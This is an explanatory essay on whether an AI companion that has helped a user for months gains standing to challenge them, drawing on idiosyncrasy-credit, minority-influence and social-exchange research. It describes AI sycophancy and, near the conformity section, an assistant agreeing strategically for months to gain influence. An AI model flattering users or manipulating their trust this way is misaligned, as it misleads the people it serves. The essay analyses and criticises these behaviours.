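# Whether long-term AI companions earn standing to challenge their users

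## The question and the argument behind it

An AI companion is an AI system that one person uses repeatedly over weeks or months and that keeps information about them between conversations. Some companies, such as the makers of Replika and Character.ai, sell these systems for companionship. General assistants, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, can come to play much the same role once they keep information about their users. Long use raises the question of whether an assistant that has helped someone for months may disagree with them more freely than it could at the start, and whether it should.

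Suppose a user named Ruth has talked to the same AI companion every day for eight months. It has helped her through a dispute with her landlord, a job application and many bad evenings, and it has a record of all of them. Now she tells it that she is going to put her savings into a restaurant a friend is opening. She hasn't asked for an opinion, only for help wording the message to her friend. If she had made the same request on the first day, a cautious assistant might have written the message and added a line about getting financial advice. May the companion now say more because of those eight months?

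If the companion were a person, most people would probably agree that a long relationship earns the standing to challenge. An old friend can ask Ruth whether she has lost her mind, but she would resent the same question from a new acquaintance.

### Who has a companion

Researchers and lawmakers mostly define AI companions by their relationship with users. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adopts an older definition, in which a companion is a robot or conversational agent with enough intelligence, autonomy and social skill to "establish and maintain long-term relationships with users". New York has regulated companions since 5 November 2025, according to the law firm Fenwick's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. The definition published by the New York State Senate covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship.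 The first feature it lists is that the system retains information on earlier sessions and the user's preferences.

Read narrowly, either definition would cover only products that companies market as friends, and would miss many people in Ruth's position. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026), 27% of American adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social interactions with systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. A third of that group, or about one in eleven of the country's adult internet users, regard the system as a friend.

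Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice, which is where disagreement is likely to come up. In most countries, young people rated their AI companionship medium more often than high or low, though almost half of the Australians with AI friends called it high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. Gallup's researchers warned against comparing these ratings with ratings of human friendships, since people may expect different things from the two.

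Evidence about long use comes from smaller groups. Of the 303 Replika and Character.ai users whom Hwang and colleagues surveyed, 139 provided chat records covering more than a month. Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, interviewed eight people about what their companions remembered, and several of them talked to one every day. One had used a bookkeeping app with a configurable personality for several years, logging expenses in it and confiding in it like a diary. Ruth is invented, but users like these make her case plausible.

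### How eight months reach the model

Persistent memory is stored information about a user that the system gives to the model in later conversations. It differs from what people usually mean by getting to know someone. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model is not trained on the individual user's information. It adapts when it runs, using what is in its input or what it can infer. The model that answers Ruth in month eight may be the same one that answered her on day one, but with more information about her in its input.

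What a companion can read depends on its design. The simplest design gives the model the full transcript by putting every past message into the context window, the text a model can take in at once. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave 38 students a chatbot that worked this way. Over two weeks, the average student used it on ten days and built up 34,416 tokens, the word-pieces in which models measure text. Someone who talked as much every day as that student did on each day of use would reach about 840,000 tokens in eight months, which would just fit in the largest windows, since these exceed a million tokens. The heaviest user built up 116,129 tokens in the two weeks and at that rate would have overrun a million-token window in about four months. Even when a history fits, the model may not use it well. Cheng, Ru and colleagues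 (2026), in *AMemGym*, observe that real histories often run well past the length at which most models work best.

Another design keeps retrieved notes. A language model goes through the conversation, picks out what looks worth saving and writes it to a store outside the context window. When Ruth sends a new message, a search brings back the few notes closest to it in meaning, and the model sees only those. (Some systems skip the note-taking and search the raw transcript.)

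The most compressed design is a summary profile of the user. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a system that loads the profile and summaries of recent sessions at the start of each session, then revises the profile at the end. The profile contains stated preferences, preferences guessed from behaviour, level of expertise and current projects. *Learning User-Aware Recall* (2026) instructs the model to write a profile of only three to five sentences, covering stable traits and not listing every event.

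Suppose that in the second month Ruth mentioned in passing that this same friend had once closed a café owing money to suppliers. A full transcript would still contain the remark among several hundred thousand tokens. A store of notes would contain it only if the model had saved it, and the companion would see it only if a message about a restaurant retrieved a note about a café. A five-sentence profile would very likely omit it and record only that Ruth is loyal to her friends and wants to leave her job. A companion working from that profile would have a long acquaintance with Ruth but lack the one fact that would make its objection worth hearing. Cheng and colleagues classify such failures by stage: the system never wrote the fact down, failed to retrieve it later, or had it but did not use it in the answer.

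Knowing about someone is also different from having helped them, although in Ruth's case the two have grown together. Akbulut and colleagues separated them in an experiment in which 992 people talked to a model about relationships on five consecutive days. Some participants got a model with no memory, and others got one that read a running summary of the earlier sessions, rewritten at the end of each day. For the rest, the researchers turned an intake survey into a profile before the first session, so the model already knew a good deal about them but had not yet helped them. The argument about long-term companions concerns the help, so a companion that only knew a lot about Ruth would not earn standing to challenge her.

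### Agreeing with Ruth and challenging her

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or mirror a user more than the facts or good advice warrant. Jain and colleagues study two forms of it. In agreement sycophancy, the model protects the user's positive self-image, so it would tell Ruth that her plan is brave. Perspective sycophancy is harder to spot because the model adopts the user's viewpoint without endorsing it. If Ruth asked how restaurants make money, it might give an accurate account told only from the perspective of people who succeeded.

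The definition depends on the word "more". Jain and colleagues accept that deciding when mirroring a person's viewpoint becomes excessive takes a value judgement, and it is similarly hard to say when agreement does. A companion that objected to everything would be no improvement. If the restaurant is a sound business and Ruth can afford to lose the money, encouraging her is good advice rather than sycophancy.

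Challenging Ruth means telling her that one of her beliefs, plans or actions may be mistaken or wrong, when she hasn't asked or evidently doesn't want to be told. The companion could do this in four ways.

The companion could correct a fact. Ruth thinks she would be repaid first if the restaurant closed, but the agreement she pasted into the chat makes her a shareholder, and shareholders are repaid after lenders. It could question the plan by asking why all the savings have to go in and what she will live on if the opening slips by six months. It could criticise her conduct, for example because she hasn't told her husband and half the money is his. Or it could decline to help. If she asks for a message telling her husband that the money is in a fixed-term deposit, the companion could refuse to write it and explain why.

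These cases require different things of the companion. Correcting the point about shareholders takes only evidence. Questioning the plan takes some idea of what Ruth wants and how much she can bear to lose, which a companion is more likely to have after eight months than at the start. Criticising how she treats her husband is a moral judgement, and Ruth could reply that it is none of the companion's business. That reply is about standing, the right to criticise someone, which a speaker can lack even when the criticism is true. If the companion declines to write the false message, it withholds its own work, and Ruth can still write the message herself. A long acquaintance might matter a lot in some of these cases and not at all in others, so the claim that "the companion should challenge her more" is too vague to accept or reject.

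### Speaking up sooner, or only more warmly

The word "more" can also refer to a change in the companion's readiness to challenge, meaning how strong the grounds must be before it speaks up, or to a change in its manner, meaning how it words what it says.

Suppose that on the first day the companion questions a financial plan only when it estimates the chance of serious loss at 50% or higher. If by month eight it speaks up at 20%, its readiness to challenge the user has risen. If it still waits for 50%, but now writes that the plan worries it where it once suggested a financial adviser, only its manner has changed.

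The number of challenges doesn't show whether a companion has become readier to speak up or is better informed. On the first day, it would have estimated a 30% chance of loss. Once it knows the story of the café, it may estimate 60% and speak up, even though its threshold is still 50%. The extra challenges then come from better information, and justifying them doesn't require a theory of goodwill.

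Memory also affects how a companion should raise a challenge. The people Guo and colleagues interviewed complained of reminders that were accurate but badly timed. One was happily singing karaoke when her companion asked whether she was okay, because she had been low two days earlier. Another said she wanted an iced drink, and a turn later her companion reminded her to avoid cold ones. The researchers draw on such accounts to distinguish three permissions: to keep a piece of information, to use it in a given context, and to mention it openly. In Ruth's case, remembering the café could lead the companion to question the plan without mentioning the café. It is fair to ask whether that is tact or concealment, and Guo and colleagues insist that using a memory silently still counts as using it.

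### The argument

The case for letting readiness rise with time has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Among people, accumulated goodwill makes dissent more acceptable.
2. A long-term companion accumulates goodwill of the same kind.
3. What makes dissent acceptable also makes it legitimate.
4. So a companion should challenge its user more readily as the relationship lengthens.

The social psychologist Edwin Hollander called the goodwill in the opening premise "idiosyncrasy credit". He meant the favourable impressions that let a group member deviate from expectations before the group imposes sanctions.

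Each step can fail while the others hold. The premise about people is an empirical claim about groups, and groups might tolerate dissent from members who are powerful or well liked, whether or not those members have ever helped anyone.

The premise about companions is also empirical, but it needs separate evidence because a finding about committees or friendships does not automatically apply to software. Ruth may value her companion the way she values a reliable car, and be no more inclined to take criticism from it than from the car. Or she may feel real goodwill toward it because it has agreed with her for eight months, in which case a serious objection would conflict with what earned that goodwill.

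Calling a challenge legitimate rather than acceptable changes the claim from what people tolerate to what they ought to tolerate. Surveys and experiments alone cannot justify that step. Ruth might tolerate a lecture about money from her charming brother-in-law, who has debts of his own, even if it is not his place to give one. She might also resent a warning from a bank clerk she has never met, even if the clerk is quite right to give it.

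Finally, the premises do not fully support the conclusion. If a challenge is legitimate, the companion may make it, but whether it should, and on weaker grounds than before, depends on matters the premises leave out. One is whether the companion's judgement of Ruth's affairs gets better or worse as it learns what pleases her. Another is how months of agreement or criticism affect her own judgement and her other relationships. It may also be unfair to use the trust she built up on bad evenings to influence what she does with her savings. Even if the argument fails, it does not follow that the companion should keep quiet about the restaurant, because it might have been right to speak just as plainly on the first day.

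## Idiosyncrasy credit: how people earn room to disagree

The first premise of the argument, that goodwill makes dissent more acceptable among people, grew out of a puzzle about leaders. In the 1950s, social psychologists tended to say that a leader freely chosen by a group both upholds its norms and has the latitude to change them. Hollander (1958), in *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*, argued that both are true, but at different times. Someone first builds up favourable impressions by doing what the group expects and visibly helping it, and can later do things for which the group would punish somebody else.

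The common summary of idiosyncrasy credit, "conform first, dissent later", leaves out most of Hollander's conditions. Some of them matter a good deal for Ruth and her companion.

### How credit builds up and runs down

In Hollander's model, credit exists only in other people's minds, so good work earns none if nobody notices it. Each person also has a separate balance with every group they belong to. A surgeon may have enough credit with her colleagues to rearrange the whole operating schedule but not enough with her choir to choose a hymn.

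Two kinds of value raise the balance. Alpha value is the weight a group gives to someone's performance in its main activities, such as a treasurer's skill with accounts. Beta value is the weight it gives to qualities that aren't specific to those activities, such as being good company or having a high position elsewhere. Deviation lowers the balance, by an amount that depends on how serious it is, how often it happens and how much credit the person already has. Put roughly:

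new credit = old credit + alpha value + beta value − cost of recent deviation

Hollander expects the terms to affect one another, and he doesn't offer this as an equation or claim that the relationship is linear. A group that finds someone likeable tends to think better of their work, which brings credit, and the credit then affects how the group sees the person. Value can also be negative, for example when a group is prejudiced against someone.

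In the formal part of the model, conformity adds no credit and only keeps a member from losing it. Hollander is looser in his discussion, where he writes that early conformity maintains or increases status, particularly when the group also sees the member contributing. Eight months of agreeing with Ruth would mostly have kept her companion from losing credit. If anything earned it credit, it was the help with the landlord and the job application.

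Which kind of value counts for more depends on what the group is for. Members of a group with a definite task give status to people who are good at the task, while members of a group that meets mainly for company give it to people they like. By analogy, someone who uses an assistant for tax returns would give it credit for different things than someone who talks to one on bad evenings.

When a person's credit reaches zero, their membership ends. The group may pressure them to leave or just stop thinking of them as a member. In Hollander's 1958 examples, an American who publicly espoused Communism would very likely use up all his credit with society at large, and a fraternity man who grew a beard might suffer a comparable loss among his friends, though the effect could range from negligible to disastrous depending on the man.

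If credit is defined as how much deviation a group allows, then people with more credit can deviate more by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. Experiments can still test where credit comes from, by checking whether competence, likeability or a record of conformity makes a group more tolerant. The premise about goodwill is also empty if "goodwill" just means being willing to put up with disagreement, so goodwill has to mean something that researchers can identify separately, such as a history of help.

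### A ledger for two members

Hollander gives no numbers, so the ones in this ledger are invented. Nadia and Colin join the committee of an amateur theatre in the same month, and each starts with 20 points out of 100. Nadia rescues the accounts and finds a cheaper hall. Colin does his share of the work. Then each proposes dropping the Christmas pantomime, which the committee has put on for thirty years.

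Suppose the proposal has a gravity of 40, and a member loses that many points multiplied by the fraction of the full 100 they lack. Nadia has 80 points, so she lacks a fifth and loses a fifth of 40, or 8 points. Hollander requires only that members with more credit lose less, and this is one simple rule that meets that requirement.

| Event | Nadia | Nadia's balance | Colin | Colin's balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
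| Joins the committee | | 20 | | 20 |
| Work for the theatre (alpha value) | +45 | 65 | +5 | 25 |
| Good company, standing in the town (beta value) | +15 | 80 | +10 | 35 |
| Proposes dropping the pantomime | −8 | 72 | −26 | 9 |
| Proposes it again a month later | −11 | 61 | −36 | 0 (excluded) |

In a footnote that most summaries of the model leave out, Hollander writes that someone with high status loses less credit than a marginal member for the same behaviour. Nadia therefore has more credit than a marginal member and also loses less of it when she disagrees.

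Each time Nadia dissents, she has less credit left, so the next objection loses her more. If she does nothing else for the theatre and keeps bringing up the pantomime, she will lose about 16 points on her third proposal and about 22 on her fourth, and the fifth would use up the rest. To keep dissenting without losing much credit, she has to keep being useful. The exact figures follow from the invented rule, but under any rule where people with more credit lose less by objecting, each objection in a series will lose them more than the last unless they gain credit in between.

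Nothing in the table depends on time. Nadia and Colin have served for exactly as long as each other, and Colin is out.

### Time, sincerity and the leader's role

In another footnote, Hollander writes that length of membership probably affects credit, and probably along a curve, but that he has set it aside so he can treat all members as if they had belonged from the beginning. He doesn't describe the curve. Credit might rise quickly in the first weeks and then level off, or it might rise and then fall once everyone has heard all of a member's opinions. Anyone who wants to infer from this model that a companion should challenge its user more in month eight than in month four has to assume a shape for the curve.

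A high balance also doesn't cover every deviation. Hollander distinguishes expectations of everyone in a group from expectations of a particular role. Leaders can break the common expectations, and can even get the group to change them, but they may quickly lose credit if they break the expectations of their own role. Nadia can make fun of the pantomime, but if she has become treasurer and doesn't produce any accounts, she is in more trouble than Colin would be, because nobody expected accounts from him. Wahrman's *Status, Expectations and Sanctions for Deviance* starts from conflicting findings that high-status members sometimes deviate with relative impunity and sometimes receive harsher penalties than lower-status members. Hollander's distinction is one way to explain both.

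Hollander adds that the group probably needs to believe that a leader who departs from their role strongly and sincerely wants to belong. Hollander and Julian (1968), in *Contemporary Trends in the Analysis of Leadership Processes*, describe some evidence for this from Nelson's study of 72 men who had spent twelve months together in the Antarctic. The men whom the others liked most as leaders closely resembled the men they liked most as followers. The main difference was that the others saw the well-liked leaders as highly motivated towards the group. A survey like this can't show whether the liking or the perceived motivation came first, since people may also assume that a man they like has the group's interests at heart. Still, the finding fits the ordinary experience that criticism is easier to take from someone who seems to be on your side.

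Finally, dissent doesn't always go against what a group expects. Hollander considers a leader who loses status by taking a passive, apparently safe course when the group wants innovation. An accountant who notices a hole in a client's plan and politely says nothing loses status in the same way. If Ruth expects frankness from her companion, staying quiet about the restaurant would use up its credit, and it could speak up without having earned any. If she expects only support, even a mild question would use some up. Hollander's model doesn't settle which of these situations a companion is in, because that depends on what Ruth has come to expect, and a companion could easily get it wrong. Hollander allows for such mistakes by including a member's error in perceiving the group's expectations as one of his variables.

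### Does it help to conform first?

The oldest evidence for the sequence predates the model. For *Group Leadership and Institutionalization*, Merei (1949) let small groups of young children in Hungarian nurseries play together until they had settled habits about the order of their games and who used which toys. He then added an older child who had shown signs of leadership elsewhere. Newcomers who tried to impose their own games generally failed, and some ended up ordering the other children to do what they were about to do anyway. The most successful newcomers joined the existing games and only later introduced small variations.

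This result looks like credit at work, but the children who waited may have been more perceptive than the others, since Merei observed which approach each child took rather than assigning it. They would also have learned more about the group by playing along, so they might have chosen variations the younger children were likely to enjoy. Their success would then have come from being better informed, much as Ruth's companion might raise a better objection because it remembers the café.

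Hollander's own test avoided this problem by scripting the dissenter's behavior. In *Competence and Conformity in the Acceptance of Influence* (1960), he had groups of male students play fifteen rounds of a game in which they jointly chose a row from a table of payoffs. One member of each group was a confederate who secretly worked for the experimenter. His suggestions were right on all but four rounds, so the others could see he was good at the game. The group had agreed beforehand on procedures, such as majority rule and an order for speaking, and the confederate broke them, early in some groups and later in others.

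Hollander measured the confederate's influence by how often the group adopted his suggestion. His influence grew over the session, as expected, since he kept being right. Groups also followed him more readily when he had kept to the procedures at first and broken them later than when he had broken them from the start. People usually cite this finding in support of "conform first, dissent later".

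The idea that people gain more influence by conforming before they deviate didn't hold up well. In a similar experiment, Wahrman and Pugh (1972), in *Competence and Conformity*, found that a competent confederate who broke the rules from the beginning had more influence on the group than one who waited, though the other members liked him less.

One possible reason is that someone who ignores the procedures and is nearly always right seems very sure of himself, and the others take his confidence as further evidence that he knows what he is doing. Whatever the reason, Wahrman and Pugh's result separates influence from liking, which the idea of credit combines. The group was prepared to take the rule-breaker's advice, though it wasn't particularly fond of him and liked him less than the polite confederate. The premise about goodwill is a claim about liking, and on this evidence liking isn't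 what gets people to follow a suggestion.

The confederate in both experiments also dissented in an odd way. He spoke out of turn and disputed the voting rule, which is very different from telling Ruth that her plans for her savings are foolish.

### What elected leaders dare, and what groups forgive

Hollander and Julian (1970) studied this question by comparing elected and appointed leaders. Groups worked on the problems of an imaginary city called Colossus and sent their decisions to a leader, who could accept or reject them. *Leadership Dynamics* (Hollander, 1978) reports that elected leaders rejected about 50% more of their groups' decisions than appointed leaders did. The messages elected leaders sent back with their rejections suggested that they felt freer to deviate.

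That large difference is in what the leaders dared to do. Premise 1 is about what the others will tolerate, and people can misjudge how much patience they have earned. Winning an election also differs from having helped for months. Hollander, who had come to see leadership as a social exchange of benefits and obligations, treats election as a benefit that the group gives in advance, after which its members feel entitled to good results. On this reading, the elected leader's credit is closer to a loan than to something already earned.

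A group may withdraw the credit it has given a leader. In an experiment that Julian, Hollander and Regula published in 1969, groups of four men prepared a defence for a fellow student accused of cheating, and a spokesman presented it to an outside authority. The researchers varied whether the spokesman was elected by the group or appointed, whether he seemed competent at the outset and whether he succeeded. Groups were satisfied with an appointed spokesman if he had looked competent or won. They were more likely to reject an elected spokesman than an appointed one if he had looked incompetent or lost.

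Two later experiments, published by Hollander and colleagues in 1977, tracked how this changes over time. In one, twelve groups of four male students worked on the problems of Colossus and were then told they had done well or badly. Elected leaders had more influence than appointed ones, and their influence rose after bad news and fell after good news. Hollander explains this as a group rallying round its leader in a crisis. The other experiment added a further phase, in which the effect wore off. When members saw no improvement, they got rid of the leader.

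So the favour people extend to a trusted figure depends on how things turn out. Hollander says the same about deviation in general. A group tolerates a leader's unusual course at first, but if it fails, the leader is more exposed to blame. Ruth will probably forgive an old friend who talks her out of the restaurant if it closes within a year. If it becomes the most popular place in town, she may be less understanding and listen less carefully next time.

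### Dissent from people with no credit

In the theory of idiosyncrasy credit, dissenters have to earn a hearing. The French social psychologist Serge Moscovici thought they could do so without conforming first, by dissenting firmly and consistently from the beginning.

The best-known evidence is an experiment by Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux (1969), which the textbook chapter *Conformity and Deviance* describes. Groups of six named the colour of 36 slides, all of them blue. In one condition, two of the six were confederates who called every slide green. The four real participants answered "green" 8.42% of the time, about three slides each, and 32% of these participants said it at least once. In another condition, the confederates said "green" for only 24 of the 36 slides, and the real participants' rate dropped to 1.25%, less than half a slide each.

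The confederates had contributed nothing to the group and were plainly wrong, but they still swayed some participants, though only when they were consistent. Afterwards each participant judged a set of ambiguous blue-green slides alone, and those who had sat with the consistent confederates were especially inclined to call the slides green. These participants had no one from the group to please, so they had presumably changed how they saw the colours.

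According to *Minority and Majority Influence in Freely Interacting Groups* (Smith, 1993), Moscovici later argued that people comply with a majority in public, whereas a minority can get them to accept an idea privately and permanently. He attributed this to the minority's style, which has to be consistent, autonomous, fair and logical without being rigid. This is hard to combine with Hollander's advice, because a member who agrees for months to build up credit and then objects has given up the consistency that Moscovici thought made a minority persuasive.

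Maass and Clark (1983) tested the distinction by giving participants a summary of a discussion about gay rights in which four people took one side and one took the other. Participants who expected the group to see their answers moved towards the majority, while those who answered anonymously moved towards the dissenter. The immediate reaction to a challenge can therefore be misleading. Ruth might dismiss an objection in the conversation and still think about it on the way to the bank.

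Charlan Nemeth, another social psychologist, argued that dissent is useful even when it doesn't win anyone over, because it gets people to think more widely. Nemeth and Wachtler (1983) showed groups of six a figure and asked them which of six more complicated figures had it hidden inside. One hiding place was easy to see and the others were hard. Confederates named the easy figure and then one of the hard ones, correctly in some groups and wrongly in others. When there were four confederates, the two real participants tended to copy them. When there were two confederates, the four real participants copied them less, but they found more correct figures that the confederates hadn't named. They didn't name more wrong ones, so they weren't just guessing more.

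If that generalises, a dissenter doesn't have to be right or liked to help. A companion that asked Ruth what she would live on during the first six months might lead her to notice a problem with the lease that the companion didn't know about.

There are good reasons to be cautious about this research. Tindale and colleagues (1990) had groups of three to six people discuss verdicts, with different numbers on each side. Smith reports that only three of the twelve kinds of group with a minority shifted towards it. In the other nine, the majority became more extreme. Smith points out that the majorities might have become even more extreme without a dissenter, which Tindale and colleagues couldn't check because they didn't compare these groups with unanimous ones. But in mock juries generally, *Conformity and Deviance* puts the success rate of minorities at about 5%.

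Dissenters find it harder to persuade people who have a personal stake in the issue. In an experiment by Trost, Maass and Kenrick (1992), students read arguments for compulsory final exams, presented as the view of either most students on campus or only a few. Some read that the exams would start in a year, before they graduated, and others that they would start in nine years. When the exams were nine years off, the minority's arguments were more persuasive than the majority's. When the students would have to sit the exams themselves, the minority's arguments still made them think harder, but they thought up objections and didn't change their opinions. Ruth has a personal stake too, because she is about to spend her own money on something she badly wants to do. A firm, consistent critic may just give her practice in defending it.

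Groups also penalize dissenters, even when the dissent does some good. Schachter (1951) placed three confederates in newly formed clubs that were discussing what to do with a juvenile delinquent called Johnny Rocco. One agreed with the group throughout, one held out against it, and one disagreed at first and then came round. Afterwards, the members nominated the holdout disproportionately often for the dull correspondence committee and were less keen to keep him in the club. They treated the one who had come round the same as the one who had always agreed. Wall, Galanes and Love (1987) studied 24 student groups and found that those that argued constructively did the best work but were the least satisfied. The groups with no conflict were the happiest, though their work was the worst.

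Moscovici's results therefore don't refute premise 1. He showed that strangers with no credit can change people's minds, but Schachter showed that groups dislike them for it. Goodwill could still make dissent more welcome, even though dissent can work without it.

Bray, Johnson and Chilstrom compared the two strategies in *Social Influence by Group Members with Minority Opinions* (1982). Their confederates joined discussion groups and argued for an unpopular position. Some agreed with the group on earlier issues first, as Hollander would recommend, and others dissented from the start, following Moscovici. Both approaches shifted opinion, but agreeing first worked better, mainly in groups of men.

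This is probably the fairest test of whether agreement should come before dissent, and its result modestly supports that order. It is also a reason for caution about companions. The confederates gained their influence by agreeing a few times, on schedule, so that the others would listen to them later, rather than by helping. That is a fairly ordinary tactic among people, but an assistant that agreed with Ruth for months for the same purpose would not be earning her trust.

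### Why the people in the middle conform most

Dissent doesn't rise steadily with credit, even if tolerance does. Several studies have found that people in the middle of a ranking conform most, and that people at the top and bottom are more like each other than like those in the middle.

Hollander begins his paper by citing Dittes and Kelley (1956), who doubted that there was any simple link between conformity and status. They gave participants false information about how well the rest of the group accepted them. People who believed they had average acceptance were especially inclined to go along with the group's judgement. Those who believed the group was close to rejecting them also went along, but mainly in public. *Middle-Status Conformity* (Phillips and Zuckerman, 2001) found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Stock analysts of high and low standing, for example, were more willing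 than those in between to advise clients to sell, advice that companies dislike and analysts seldom give.

The usual explanation is that people in the middle have gained a position they could easily lose, while those at the top feel safe and those at the bottom have little left to protect. Colin, with 35 points, has far more reason to keep quiet about the pantomime than Nadia does, and more than a member with 3 points who was going to leave anyway.

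These studies measure how much deviation people risk, while Hollander wrote about how much a group allows, so they don't contradict him. But people's behaviour doesn't show how much a group would tolerate, because someone who has begun to earn trust may become more timid for a while. A companion isn't anxious about its position the way Colin is, but the company that sells it has subscribers to lose and may have more reason to avoid offending an established customer than one trying the product for the first time.

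### From committees to a pair

The experiments support a narrower claim than premise 1. People who have proved useful to a group are usually penalised less for departing from its common expectations, as long as the others think they are on the group's side and the departure doesn't end badly. Competence seems to matter more than niceness. The evidence for conforming first is mixed, since the classic experiment supports it, the re-examination of that experiment supports the opposite, and the direct comparison with Moscovici only slightly favours Hollander. Goodwill isn't necessary for changing someone's mind, and there is no evidence here that the passage of time matters apart from what happens during it.

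Even this much is hard to apply to two people who have known each other for years. Most of these experiments brought strangers together for a single day, and often all of them were male students. Hollander and Julian themselves complained that laboratory groups were too "ephemeral" for studying how followers come to identify with a leader. A few rounds of a payoff game can give someone a reputation for being good at the game, but not the standing a friend has after sitting with Ruth through her divorce, or the resentments that friend may have built up over the same period.

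A pair also has no majority. In Schachter's clubs, the holdout disagreed with a whole group, whose members could reassure each other. If Ruth decides that a friend's objection was out of order, there is no third person to tell her she is overreacting, and if she ends the friendship, no group is left. A single remark may therefore be riskier in a friendship than in a group. It may also be less risky, because Ruth can't replace a friend of twenty years as easily as a committee can replace Colin.

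Hollander assumes that people hold one overall balance of credit for each group member, though he admits this is an approximation. It may be close enough in a committee with one main task, but Ruth might accept any criticism of her love life from a friend who has always been right about men and ignore the same friend's views on restaurants. If people keep a separate balance for each subject, helping Ruth with a landlord and a job application would earn someone very little room to question what she does with her savings.

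## Social exchange: what goodwill obliges and who holds power

Social exchange theories suit a pair like Ruth and an old friend better than Hollander's model does. They explain relationships by what people gain, give up and owe in their exchanges with each other. The sociologists who developed them around 1960 often started with two people and built up to groups.

Homans (1958), in *Social Behavior as Exchange*, compared two people dealing with each other to a pigeon that gets corn for pecking a target and keeps pecking until it is full or tired. He thought the main difference was that the two people reward each other, often with help or approval. Both tend to settle on the behavior whose rewards most exceed its drawbacks, which include anything they gave up to do it. As a result, people who get a lot from others come under pressure to give a lot back.

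Homans's main example came from Peter Blau, another sociologist, who had studied sixteen agents in a federal law-enforcement agency. The agents wrote reports that could lead to a firm being taken to court, and they were often unsure of the rules. Asking the supervisor made them look incompetent, so they asked each other, although the agency officially forbade it. The agent who asked got an answer but had to admit that the other knew more, while the expert gained prestige but lost working time. Both drawbacks grew with repeated requests, so the less skilled agents mostly paired off with one another, accepting worse advice that they could return in kind.

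### Favours without a price

Blau (1964), in *Exchange and Power in Social Life*, distinguished social exchange from buying and selling because the parties leave the return unspecified. A mortgage states the sum owed, whereas someone who gives a dinner party expects an invitation at some point but can't bargain over it or enforce it, and so has to trust the guests. People therefore tend to start small. A worker helps a colleague once or twice and loses little if nothing comes back. If the colleague returns the help, larger favours follow and trust grows.

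Hollander set aside the effect of time, but Blau gives a reason time might matter indirectly. Trust can grow only as fast as occasions for favours arise, and those occasions take months or years to accumulate.

In *The Norm of Reciprocity* (1960), the sociologist Alvin Gouldner attributed this behaviour to a moral rule, found in almost every society, that people should help those who have helped them and should not injure them. How much someone owes depends on how badly they needed the help, how much the giver had, why the giver seems to have helped and whether the giver was free to refuse. Ruth owes more to a friend who lends her the last of their wages than to a rich uncle who will never miss the money. Blau thought self-interest would produce much the same behaviour without the rule, since neighbours will soon stop lending tools to a man who never does anything in return.

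The ban on injuring a helper makes it easier for the helper to criticise the person they helped, and harder for that person to criticise back. Suppose the friend tells Ruth that the restaurant is a mistake, and Ruth feels insulted. The friend's past help gives her a reason to let it go. If Ruth had done all the helping, the friend would have had a reason to keep quiet.

Blau's account also limits how the friend can use this advantage. Her past help may make Ruth more willing to listen, but it doesn't entitle her to a hearing, because the person who owes a favour chooses how to return it. Ruth might prefer to return hers with a birthday dinner. If the friend says that Ruth has to hear her out after everything she did during the divorce, she is demanding a specific return for help she gave as a gift.

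### What a free Coke buys

In 1971, Dennis Regan published the best-known test of whether a favour creates an obligation. *Cheers to that. The Reciprocity effect in action* (Behaviour Change, 2015), a post on a University of Warwick student blog, describes the procedure. Each of 81 male students at Stanford waited with a confederate posing as another participant. A phone rang, and the confederate answered it either pleasantly or with open hostility. The two then rated paintings in separate places.

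During a break the confederate went out. In one version he returned with a Coke for himself and one for the participant, and in another he returned with nothing. In a third he returned with nothing and the experimenter gave them both a Coke, so the participant had the drink without owing the confederate for it. Later the confederate passed the participant a note asking him to buy raffle tickets for a new gym at the confederate's old high school.

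Participants bought 1.73 tickets on average when the confederate had brought the Coke, 1.08 when the experimenter had, and 0.92 when nobody had. Most of the effect therefore came from who had done the favour, as a Coke from the experimenter raised sales only slightly. Participants bought slightly more from the pleasant confederate than from the hostile one, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. However, *Have a chocolate, now please join us?* (2015), another post on the Behaviour Change blog, reports that the experimenter's Coke also seemed to help sales a little when the confederate had been pleasant.

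Goei (2003), in *The Path from Favors to Compliance*, argues that gratitude could explain Regan's result just as well as obligation, though people usually take the result as proof of obligation. Regan measured how much participants liked the confederate but not whether they felt obliged, and inferred obligation because liking didn't explain the result. Goei describes obligation as "I have to", an unpleasant feeling that people act to get rid of, and gratitude as "I want to". In a preliminary study, Goei tried to produce the two feelings separately by having a confederate hand over a soft drink and say either that the participant owed him one or that there was no need to pay him back. The results of the main experiment favoured gratitude as the reason people comply.

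Shaw (2008), in *The Effects of Liking and Obligation on Compliance*, also questions how much obligation increases compliance. A confederate led students to a laboratory that had supposedly moved, and asked them on the way to come back afterwards and help organise some books. In one experiment with 60 students, the confederate then bumped into someone in the doorway and either apologised, swore or said nothing. The odds that a student came back were 4.5 times as high after the apology as after the silence. Swearing made no clear difference, perhaps because some students seemed to find it funny. In a later experiment that varied both liking and obligation, obligation didn't get students to help someone they disliked.

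That conflicts with Regan, whose hostile confederate sold extra tickets too. The size of the request may explain the difference. In *Behavioral effects of interpersonal attraction* (1971), an experiment with 60 women, participants complied more with people they liked only when the request was fairly large. Asking someone to listen while you pick apart their savings plan is a much larger request than asking them to buy a raffle ticket, so liking may matter more to Ruth than it did to Regan's students. It may also matter more to her than it did to the groups in Wahrman and Pugh's experiment, who took suggestions from a rule-breaker they didn't much like. He was helping them win a game and wanted nothing from them.

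A student who buys a ticket to repay someone for a Coke has not formed an opinion about the gym. Likewise, if Ruth gives up the restaurant because she feels she owes it to her friend, she has complied with the friend's objection without considering it, and she may later resent both the friend and the advice.

### Who needs whom

Blau noticed that gifts can make people friends or make one of them the other's superior. The kula, a ceremonial exchange in the western Pacific, gave men friendly partners in distant and dangerous places. In the potlatch of the American Northwest, people competed for rank by giving things away. Both patterns appeared on a smaller scale among the agents in the law-enforcement agency, who exchanged help with their equals and deferred to experts in return for advice.

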